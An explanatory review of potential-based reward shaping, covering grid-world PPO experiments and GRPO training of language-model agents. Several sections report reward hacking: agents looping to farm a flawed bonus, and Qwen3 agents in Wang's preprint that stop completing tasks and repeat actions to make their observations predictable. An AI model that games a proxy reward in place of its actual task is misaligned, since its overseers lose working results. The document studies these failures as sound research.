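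The experiments compared two potentials, both −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The straight-line potential is minus the distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, divided by that distance at the start. The shortest-path potential instead measures distance as the number of moves along the shortest route around the obstacles, which is 12 from the start. Other agents trained without shaping or with a bonus that does not come from a potential. Each combination of reward, task and view size had ten runs of 3 million steps.

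The researchers published their planned main comparisons and statistical tests before running the experiments. This practice, called pre-registration, prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards. The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is the success rate averaged over all of training and ranges from 0 to 1. An agent that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same final level late.

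The table gives the differences in this average, with 95 per cent intervals and p-values corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Comparison | Obstacle | 7 by 7 view | 5 by 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path minus straight line | lava | +0.39 (0.18 to 0.60), p = 0.014 | +0.34 (0.15 to 0.54), p = 0.010 |
| Shortest path minus no shaping | lava | +0.27 (0.09 to 0.48), p = 0.0499 | +0.35 (0.18 to 0.54), p = 0.007 |
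| Straight line minus no shaping | lava | −0.12 (−0.39 to 0.16), p = 1.0 | +0.02 (−0.23 to 0.26), p = 0.91 |
| Shortest path minus no shaping | wall | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.09), p = 1.0 | −0.29 (−0.57 to −0.02), p = 0.22 |
| Straight line minus no shaping | wall | +0.02 (−0.06 to 0.09), p = 1.0 | −0.12 (−0.16 to −0.07), p = 0.002 |

The shortest-path potential helped with the lava because the unshaped agents had trouble finding the opening. After about 100,000 steps, they rarely died, and most of their failed episodes ran out of time. In five runs examined more closely, 88 per cent of those episodes ended before the agent had crossed the line. With the larger view, 23 per cent of all test episodes ended this way under the straight-line potential, compared with 6 per cent under the shortest-path potential.

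With the wall and the larger view, unshaped agents averaged 0.89, which left little room for improvement. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential clearly slowed learning, although it satisfied the formula exactly. By the end, those agents had nearly caught up, with a success rate of 0.93 compared with 0.96 without shaping.

The gain from the shortest-path potential may not carry over to larger problems. Computing the potential requires a complete map, and a designer who has one has already solved most of a 9-by-9 grid task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar normalised rewards in every run and used one preset configuration of PPO, without tuning it for each reward. The preset omits the bonus for random behaviour that other configurations use to keep an agent from settling on a policy too early.

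The comparison of view sizes was inconclusive. Its pre-registered measure was the number of steps between crossing the line and reaching the goal. For the straight-line potential with lava, the benefit of shaping was an estimated 4.5 steps larger with the smaller view, with an interval from 17.7 steps larger to 6.6 steps smaller. That interval includes effects large enough to matter.

### A bonus that changed the best policy

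The bonus that was not based on a potential rewarded each move that reduced the straight-line distance, with no deduction when the distance grew. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned either task. In tests without random moves, they looped in almost every episode.

Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and gains at most 0.118 each time. That adds up to about 6.4 over 324 steps, but the agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 per episode, so they must have found longer loops, which waste fewer steps on turning. With γ = 0.99, collecting reward at that rate gives a discounted return of about 3.3 over an episode, compared with about 1.8 for going straight to the goal, including the bonuses on the way. The agents had learned the behaviour that the reward favoured, so longer training would not have corrected them.

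Wang and colleagues saw the same failure in a reward function written by a language model. The function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent was supposed to fetch a key and open a door, but it walked in circles and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time.

### Loops without a changed optimum

Some agents with the shortest-path potential also got stuck in loops, although reaching the goal remained their best policy. With the wall and the smaller view, 3 of 10 runs never learned the task, while the other 7 ended with success rates between 0.94 and 1. All 10 unshaped agents learned it. The average difference of −0.29 in the table is therefore not typical of individual runs.

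Three failures against none is weak evidence with so few runs. If three failures were distributed at random among 20 runs, all three would be in the same group about 21 per cent of the time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not plan this comparison in advance, and they label it exploratory.

They first suspected the per-step term, which rewards an agent for standing still when the potential is negative. In the failed runs, agents received 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward when an episode timed out, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. An agent that spends an entire episode at a fraction x of its starting distance from the goal receives 1 + 2.24x. The timeout totals therefore suggest that the agents were circling 8 to 9.5 moves from the goal, where the term gave them 0.007 to 0.008 per step.

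To test this explanation, they added 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states. After this shift, an agent at the same distance from the goal loses 0.002 to 0.003 per step by standing still. If the reward for standing still had caused the loops, they should have become rarer. But the share of test episodes with a loop was 0.47, compared with 0.41 before the shift, and 2 of the 10 new runs also never learned. The new runs used the same ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, as the earlier runs. One seed failed both times, two failed only before the shift, and one failed only after it.

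Khabibullaev and Dandekar reasonably conclude that the per-step term alone cannot explain the failures, but the shift also changed the reward for finishing. After the shift, the cell next to the goal had a potential of 0.917, which the agent lost on its last step. The task's reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324), which falls below 0.917 after step 30, so an agent that finished later received a negative reward for its last step. Müller and Kudenko had warned in 2025 that a shift can drive exploration away from all terminal states, including the goal.

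This penalty had an effect early in training. After 500,000 steps, 5 of the 10 shifted runs still had success rates below 5 per cent, compared with 3 before the shift. Averaged over all of training, the success rate was 0.32 lower than without shaping (interval 0.12 to 0.55). The shift may have removed one cause of failure and added another, so the test does not completely rule out the per-step term. The other possible causes, the critic's limited view and the normalised rewards, remain untested.

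### Why a step into lava pays

Lava is a terminal state, so its potential has to be 0. If the agent is halfway to the goal, with a potential of −0.5, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The best step towards the goal, one cell in a straight line, raises the potential to about −0.38 and earns 0.99 × (−0.38) + 0.5, or about 0.12.

Dying is still never the best policy. An agent that continues to the goal collects the same 0.5 in discounted shaping rewards, spread over the remaining steps, and then the task's own reward, worth about 0.9 from the halfway point. Its total is about 1.4, compared with 0.5 for entering the lava.

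An untrained agent has no estimate of those later rewards. If the critic's estimates are all 0, PPO scores an action by a weighted sum of the rewards that follow, and in this configuration the weight is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 at each step. Stepping into the lava scores 0.5, standing still scores 0.08, and taking one step towards the goal and then standing still scores 0.18, so the update favours the lava. Once the critic has learned V − Φ, stepping into the lava produces an error of 0.5 − (V + 0.5) = −V. This error is negative, and so discourages the step, as soon as the agent has some chance of reaching the goal.

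*Reward Machines* (2020) had already described the effect in a task where an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. A small automaton tracks the agent's progress, and the program computes a potential of −0.9 before the agent has the coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 when the episode ends. Breaking a decoration ends the task in failure but earns a shaping reward of 0.9, or 1 if the agent already has the coffee. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing earns about 0.1 per step, and picking up the coffee earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0.

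Shaping still helped ordinary Q-learning in that paper's grid worlds. In an environment with moving balls, where one neural network had to learn ten tasks at once, shaping made every method perform worse. The experiments do not show whether the rewards for bad endings were responsible.

### Deaths during training

Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training, then counted the deaths. The table shows the share of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps that ended in lava, and the average success rate over all of training.

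| Training reward | Early deaths, 7 by 7 view | Average success | Early deaths, 5 by 5 view | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.225 | 0.56 | 0.187 | 0.44 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.289 | 0.84 | 0.430 | 0.79 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.45 | 0.582 | 0.45 |
| Straight-line potential, lowered near lava | 0.563 | 0.47 | not tested | not tested |
| Bonus without a potential | 0.077 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |

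The pre-registered comparisons did not include death rates, but the largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential raised the death rate by 0.39 (interval 0.30 to 0.48).

The reward for entering lava cannot be the only cause, because both potentials give similar rewards for it and the straight-line potential led to more deaths. That potential probably caused more deaths because its distances ignore the lava. It rewards the agent for walking straight up to the line of lava, where the next step in the same direction is fatal. The shortest-path potential instead rewards the agent for moving along the line to the opening.

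Lowering the potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava did not prevent deaths. The change discourages the agent from entering those cells, but it also raises the reward for stepping from them into the lava by 0.118. It can also penalise entering the opening, which is in the same line as the lava.

With the smaller view, an unshaped agent and one with the straight-line potential had almost the same average success, 0.44 and 0.45, but the straight-line potential tripled the share of early episodes that ended in death. A plot of success alone would not have shown this harm. The shortest-path potential more than doubled that share, but also made the agents learn much faster. The best policy was the same in all these cases.

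In a simulation, the extra deaths only use up computing time, and faster learning is usually worth that. When a robot learns on real hardware, each failure could break the machine or injure someone, and a guarantee about the final policy does not undo the damage. The designer therefore has to limit the total number of accidents, which depends on every policy the agent tries during training.

The task reward in LavaCrossing also gives the agent no more reason to avoid dying than to avoid running out of time, since both earn 0. A designer who wants the agent to treat death as worse can add a penalty for lava to the task reward. With a penalty of 1, the step into lava from halfway would earn −0.5 instead of 0.5. The agent would still have to enter the lava a few times to learn this. Preventing the first accidents requires a separate safeguard, such as shielding, in which a program blocks actions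 known to be dangerous.

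## 2026: language-model agents trained on group-normalised rewards

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid-world agents learned with PPO, whose critic gradually cancels the potential. Many developers instead train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant baseline for language-model agents, which carry out a task over many turns by giving commands or calling tools. GRPO compares the rewards from several attempts at the same task and rescales the differences. In its usual form, GRPO removes all effect of exact shaping, but it can also turn a tiny, faulty shaping reward into the main signal the model learns from.

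### Comparing attempts within a group

For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, or of whole episodes if it acts in an environment. If attempt i earns a total reward of R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others −0.5. The program then makes all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an attempt more or less likely, depending on its advantage. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a useful turn and a useless one in the same episode therefore receive the same credit. *ProAS* (2026) derives the same result from the gradient.

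The group mean replaces a critic, which saves the memory that a second network would need. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026), dividing by the group's standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size, giving larger steps for prompts on which the model's rewards vary little. In the paper's experiments, this division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion.

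If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Absolute to Relative* that fewer than 40 per cent of prompts still gave mixed results late in training. Long tasks that the model rarely completes have the same problem from the start, so developers have a strong reason to add rewards for intermediate steps.

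### Exact shaping cancels out

Suppose a developer adds exact potential-based shaping, with γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end of each episode. All attempts in a group start from the same state s_0, so the telescoping identity gives each of them the same shift:

R′_i = R_i − Φ(s_0).

The group mean also shifts by −Φ(s_0) and the standard deviation does not change, so every advantage is the same as it was without shaping. If Φ(s_0) is 0.3 in the example above, the totals become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, and the advantages are still 1.5 and −0.5.

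This result is stronger than policy invariance because shaping leaves every update unchanged, so no potential, however good or bad, can affect the speed of learning. The same cancellation occurs with γ below 1 if the program discounts the rewards in each total by the same γ that appears in F.

Group normalisation makes small violations of the invariance conditions matter much more than before. If F uses γ = 0.99 but the program sums the rewards without discounting, a small remainder from each step stays in the total. When every attempt in a group fails, these remainders are the only difference between the totals, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to the size of an ordinary reward difference. If the potentials are positive, training then discourages the attempts that spent the most time in promising states.

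A non-zero final potential has a similar effect. If four failed attempts end at potentials of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Multiplying the potential by 0.001 beforehand would not change these advantages.

### Normalising single steps

Shaping can affect GRPO if the program gives different steps different credit. In the process-supervision variant described in *LLM Post-Training* (2025), the model receives a reward at the end of each reasoning step. The program normalises these rewards across the group, then credits each token with the sum of the normalised rewards that follow. If μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of all step rewards in the group, exact shaping gives a step from state s, with n steps left, an advantage of

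(remaining task reward − Φ(s) − nμ)/σ.

The term −Φ(s) is a harmless baseline, but nμ depends on how many more steps the model takes. Suppose two attempts fail, one after 5 steps and the other after 10, and Φ(s_0) is 0.5. Each receives a total of −0.5 from shaping, so the mean reward per step, μ, is −1/15. Before division by σ, the advantage at the start is −0.17 for the short attempt and +0.17 for the long one. Training therefore favours longer failed attempts, even though the shaping formula is correct.

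Other programs treat each step as a separate sample and credit it only with its own reward. Telescoping then doesn't preserve policy invariance, because the rewards are never summed across steps. In F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the second term is already fixed when the model acts, so the model gets a bonus of Φ(s′) for reaching a promising state, and Φ(s′) is subtracted only from the next step's reward. If the way around a wall leads from a potential of 5 to one of 4, the first step of the detour earns −1 and standing still earns 0. The agent therefore learns to stay at the wall, even though the detour loses nothing over the whole episode.

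### A reward for accurate predictions

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a reward of this second kind. The work is a preprint from July by a single independent researcher. It covers 74 training runs, three of them unfinished when Wang wrote it up, and he published coded fingerprints of his predictions before the corresponding runs ended. He trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in three environments:

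- ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, with a reward of 10 for success and a limit of 50 steps.
- WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores from 0 to 1 how well a purchase matches a request.
- HiddenRule-Gym, a synthetic world of rooms and devices with rules that the agent has to discover.

At each step, the model predicted some features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program compared the prediction with what happened and gave it a score Φ_t between 0 and 1. The extra reward was

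λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}),

with λ = 0.1 in most runs. Over an episode, these rewards add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), which is never larger than 0.1. Compared with a reward of 10 for success, that looks harmless.

But the program computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of a group, up to 200 values for four episodes of 50 steps. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9, which confirms this, because a normalised value in a pool of n values cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n. That limit is 1.5 for four episodes and about 14 for 200 steps.

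### How the coefficient disappears

In a group where every episode fails, the task reward is the same throughout and drops out when the program subtracts the mean. If the prediction reward is the only thing left that varies, and s is the unscaled change in the prediction score, the advantage is

(λs − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s).

The coefficient λ cancels, so making the reward ten times smaller does not reduce its effect. Wang checked this with the 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld.

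| λ | Size of the advantages in failed groups | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | up to 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | up to 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | up to 7.2 | 1.0% |

The sweep fits the formula but cannot prove that the prediction reward was responsible, as Wang acknowledges. The agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action, and λ would also have had no effect if that penalty had dominated the differences in reward. The penalty probably had more influence at first. A healthy 1.7-billion-parameter model made invalid actions on 17 per cent of steps, which gives the penalty a standard deviation of about 0.038. With λ = 0.01, the prediction reward's standard deviation cannot exceed 0.01. In that run, the prediction reward could therefore dominate only after invalid actions had fallen to about 1 per cent of steps.

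Wang's baseline runs had the same penalty and the same division but no added prediction signal, and they never collapsed. This is the stronger evidence that the penalty was not the sole cause.

### Agents that made their world predictable

Wang reports that, outside HiddenRule-Gym, all eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual division collapsed. He does not name the eleven, and his inventory marks twelve such runs as collapsed, so he probably left out the one in which λ gradually fell to zero. The collapses occurred at all three model sizes, with groups of 4, 8 and 16 episodes, and in both ALFWorld and WebShop.

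In ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34 per cent after 25 training steps, began to fall at about step 45 and was zero at step 85. The smallest model reached zero at step 30 and the largest at step 65, although Wang had predicted that the largest would last longest. By the end, the models predicted their observations perfectly but used all 50 steps in each episode without ever completing a task.

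The collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and 93 per cent of its actions repeated the previous one. Only 0.5 per cent of its actions were invalid, a better rate than the healthy model's. The preprint's title refers to the old puzzle of why agents that try to minimise surprise don't retreat into a dark room and stay there.

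The reward for changes in accuracy produced this behaviour because it was credited to single steps, which turned it into a direct bonus of λΦ_t for an accurate prediction. Otherwise, an agent whose predictions are always perfect would earn nothing from it. Accurate predictions are easy in a familiar place, but staying there reduces the number of successes. In more groups, every episode then fails, and only the prediction reward and the penalty vary. The share of such groups eventually reached 100 per cent in the two runs where Wang recorded it.

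The collapsed models did not recover. Wang resumed one collapsed run without the division, and all 11 tests over the next 50 steps showed zero success. The division no longer inflated anything, but no episode succeeded, so the model could not learn from the task reward. Withdrawing the prediction reward early, while the model was still improving, prevented a collapse, and that run ended at 40.1 per cent success.

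In WebShop, the success rate fell from 60.4 to 1.0 per cent with a small catalogue and from 29.2 to 0.5 per cent with a large one. In HiddenRule-Gym, the smallest model barely did better than random play even without the extra reward, so its performance could not fall far.

### Removing the division

The central experiment changed one setting, so that the program still subtracted the group mean but no longer divided by the standard deviation. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in ALFWorld, both averaged over the last six checks during training and in a final test of 140 games.

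| Run | End of training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-failure groups left out | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Random scores in place of prediction scores | 23.4% | not tested |

Without the division, advantages in failed groups shrank to about 0.1 and the model did as well as the baseline. The prediction reward still did not help, since the agent without it did at least as well. Leaving out the groups where every episode failed also prevented the collapse, but it discarded 23 to 77 per cent of the samples at each step.

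Results with other learning methods support the same diagnosis. Training with the prediction reward did not collapse under PPO with a critic, or under a method that subtracts the mean of the other attempts without dividing. It also did not collapse under REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It did collapse under GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps and keeps the division within groups. These were single runs, however, and most of the other tests of the mechanism also had only one run per setting. All the main comparisons used one family of models and a quarter of the usual training budget.

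Wang also used the correct predictions as an extra training target instead of a reward. Three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5 per cent in the final test, compared with 44.1 per cent for three baseline runs. Targets made of random words did at least as well, reaching 87.1 per cent in one run, so the gain did not come from learning to predict the environment. At 8 billion parameters, two of three runs with the correct predictions ended at zero success.

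### What this says about exact potentials

Wang's reward violates the conditions of the 1999 theorem even before normalisation, as he partly acknowledges. It scores the model's own predictions, so the potential depends on the learner's behaviour as well as the state of the environment. The final potential is also not zero, and the starting potential can differ within a group because the model makes a new first prediction in each attempt.

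The ablation shows that the division was necessary for the collapse in this setup. No run tested whether a correct potential would also have led to collapse, because none used a potential that depended only on the environment and ended at zero. The inventory also lists no run that changed only the unit of normalisation, from single steps to whole episodes. According to the algebra, a correct potential would have no effect on whole-episode totals in such a run, but Wang's reward would still leave λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), which the division would enlarge in failed groups.

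In the run with random scores, the scores varied as much as the real ones, but the model could not influence them. Success fell by half but never got stuck at zero. Amplified noise is therefore enough to do serious damage, but the complete collapse seems to require a reward that the model can raise by its own behaviour.

### Claims of invariance for process rewards

A process reward is a reward for intermediate steps in reasoning or a task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists potential-based shaping as a common way to provide such rewards without altering the optimal policy. Exact potentials cancel in GRPO's whole-episode totals, so a process reward that changes the results there must violate one of the conditions of the policy-invariance guarantee.

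Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim that their reward preserves the set of optimal policies. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct one earns 1 − α + αq, where q is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning and α is 0.2. If a model can answer every question correctly, any policy that maximises this reward does so. But the set of optimal policies still changes, because always answering correctly with mediocre reasoning is no longer optimal. If perfect accuracy is impossible, a less accurate policy can earn more than a more accurate one. A policy that is right 90 per cent of the time with q = 0.1 earns 0.738 on average, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time with q = 0.9 earns 0.784.

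The quality bonus is a nonzero final potential. GRPO also cancels α in groups where every answer is correct, so four correct answers with q of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have advantages from −1.16 to 1.16. The model therefore learns to avoid some of its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues want the model to distinguish between correct answers, and training with the bonus improved average scores by about 2 to 4 points over training on correctness alone. These gains are evidence that rewarding good reasoning helps, but they come from a changed objective. The reward also avoids Wang's problem, because wrong answers earn no bonus and so a group of failures still gives no signal.

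*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference of scores to reward a model when a tool helps it answer a question about an image. The answer the model would give before using the tool and the one it gives afterwards each score 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the reward is the second score minus the first. The paper names a turn-level potential from another paper as its "soundness anchor", but the difference alone is not exact shaping, which would also add the first score before the tool call and subtract the second at the end. Without those two terms, a model that is wrong at first and then right earns 2, while one that is right both times earns 0. The program also normalises this reward separately and ignores it when it is negative, so the potentials would not cancel even if the terms were added. A separate reward for the final answer limits the damage but does not remove the incentive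 to start with a wrong answer.

*SHAPE* (2026) bases its process reward on potential-based shaping but uses a discount factor that depends on the length of each reasoning segment. If the learner adds up rewards without discounting, each segment leaves a remainder of (γ_k − 1)Φ(s′), where γ_k is the factor for segment k and Φ(s′) is the potential at its end. For example, if two segments both end at a potential of 0.8, the longer one, with a factor of 0.9, loses 0.08, while the shorter one, with a factor of 0.98, loses 0.016. This penalty serves the method's aim of shortening reasoning, but it changes which policy is best. The potentials would cancel only if the learner discounted later rewards by the same factors, as in the correct treatment of skipped frames.

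*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using the predicted remaining length of the text as the potential. It requires the learner and the shaping reward to use the same discount and the potential to stay fixed during training, and it acknowledges that policy invariance is no longer guaranteed if the potential changes along with the model. The predicted length should be close to zero when an answer ends naturally, but when a token limit cuts the answer off, a program that learns from complete returns has to set the potential to zero. If all these conditions hold, the shaping would have no effect on ordinary GRPO, though it could still help a method with a critic.

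*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses telescoping to give different steps different credit. The method adds up process rewards from the start to the current step, which leaves the model's value for the current state. That value depends on the latest action and changes as the model learns. It can estimate future success, but it does not cancel like a fixed potential.

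The derivation fits best in Li, Vu and colleagues' *Beyond Imitation* (2025). They start from a model trained to imitate good answers and show that, under their assumptions, each token's log-probability equals a task reward plus V(s′) − V(s). There is no discount, V is zero at the end, and the imitation-trained model stays fixed. They train with REINFORCE on the sum of the rewards that follow each token, so the potential only subtracts V(s) from each return, as a baseline would.

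Li and colleagues use a different reward in practice, because they found that log-probabilities alone favour short answers. From each token's log-probability, they subtract the log-probability that an earlier version of the model gives to the same token. This also subtracts the task reward implied by that earlier version, which is not a potential. They give a separate bound for this step, and the possible loss grows with the length of the answer. If the two rewards differ by at most 0.01 per token, the loss for a 500-token answer could be as large as 2 × 500 × 0.01 = 10, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if training raises the substitute reward by more than 10.
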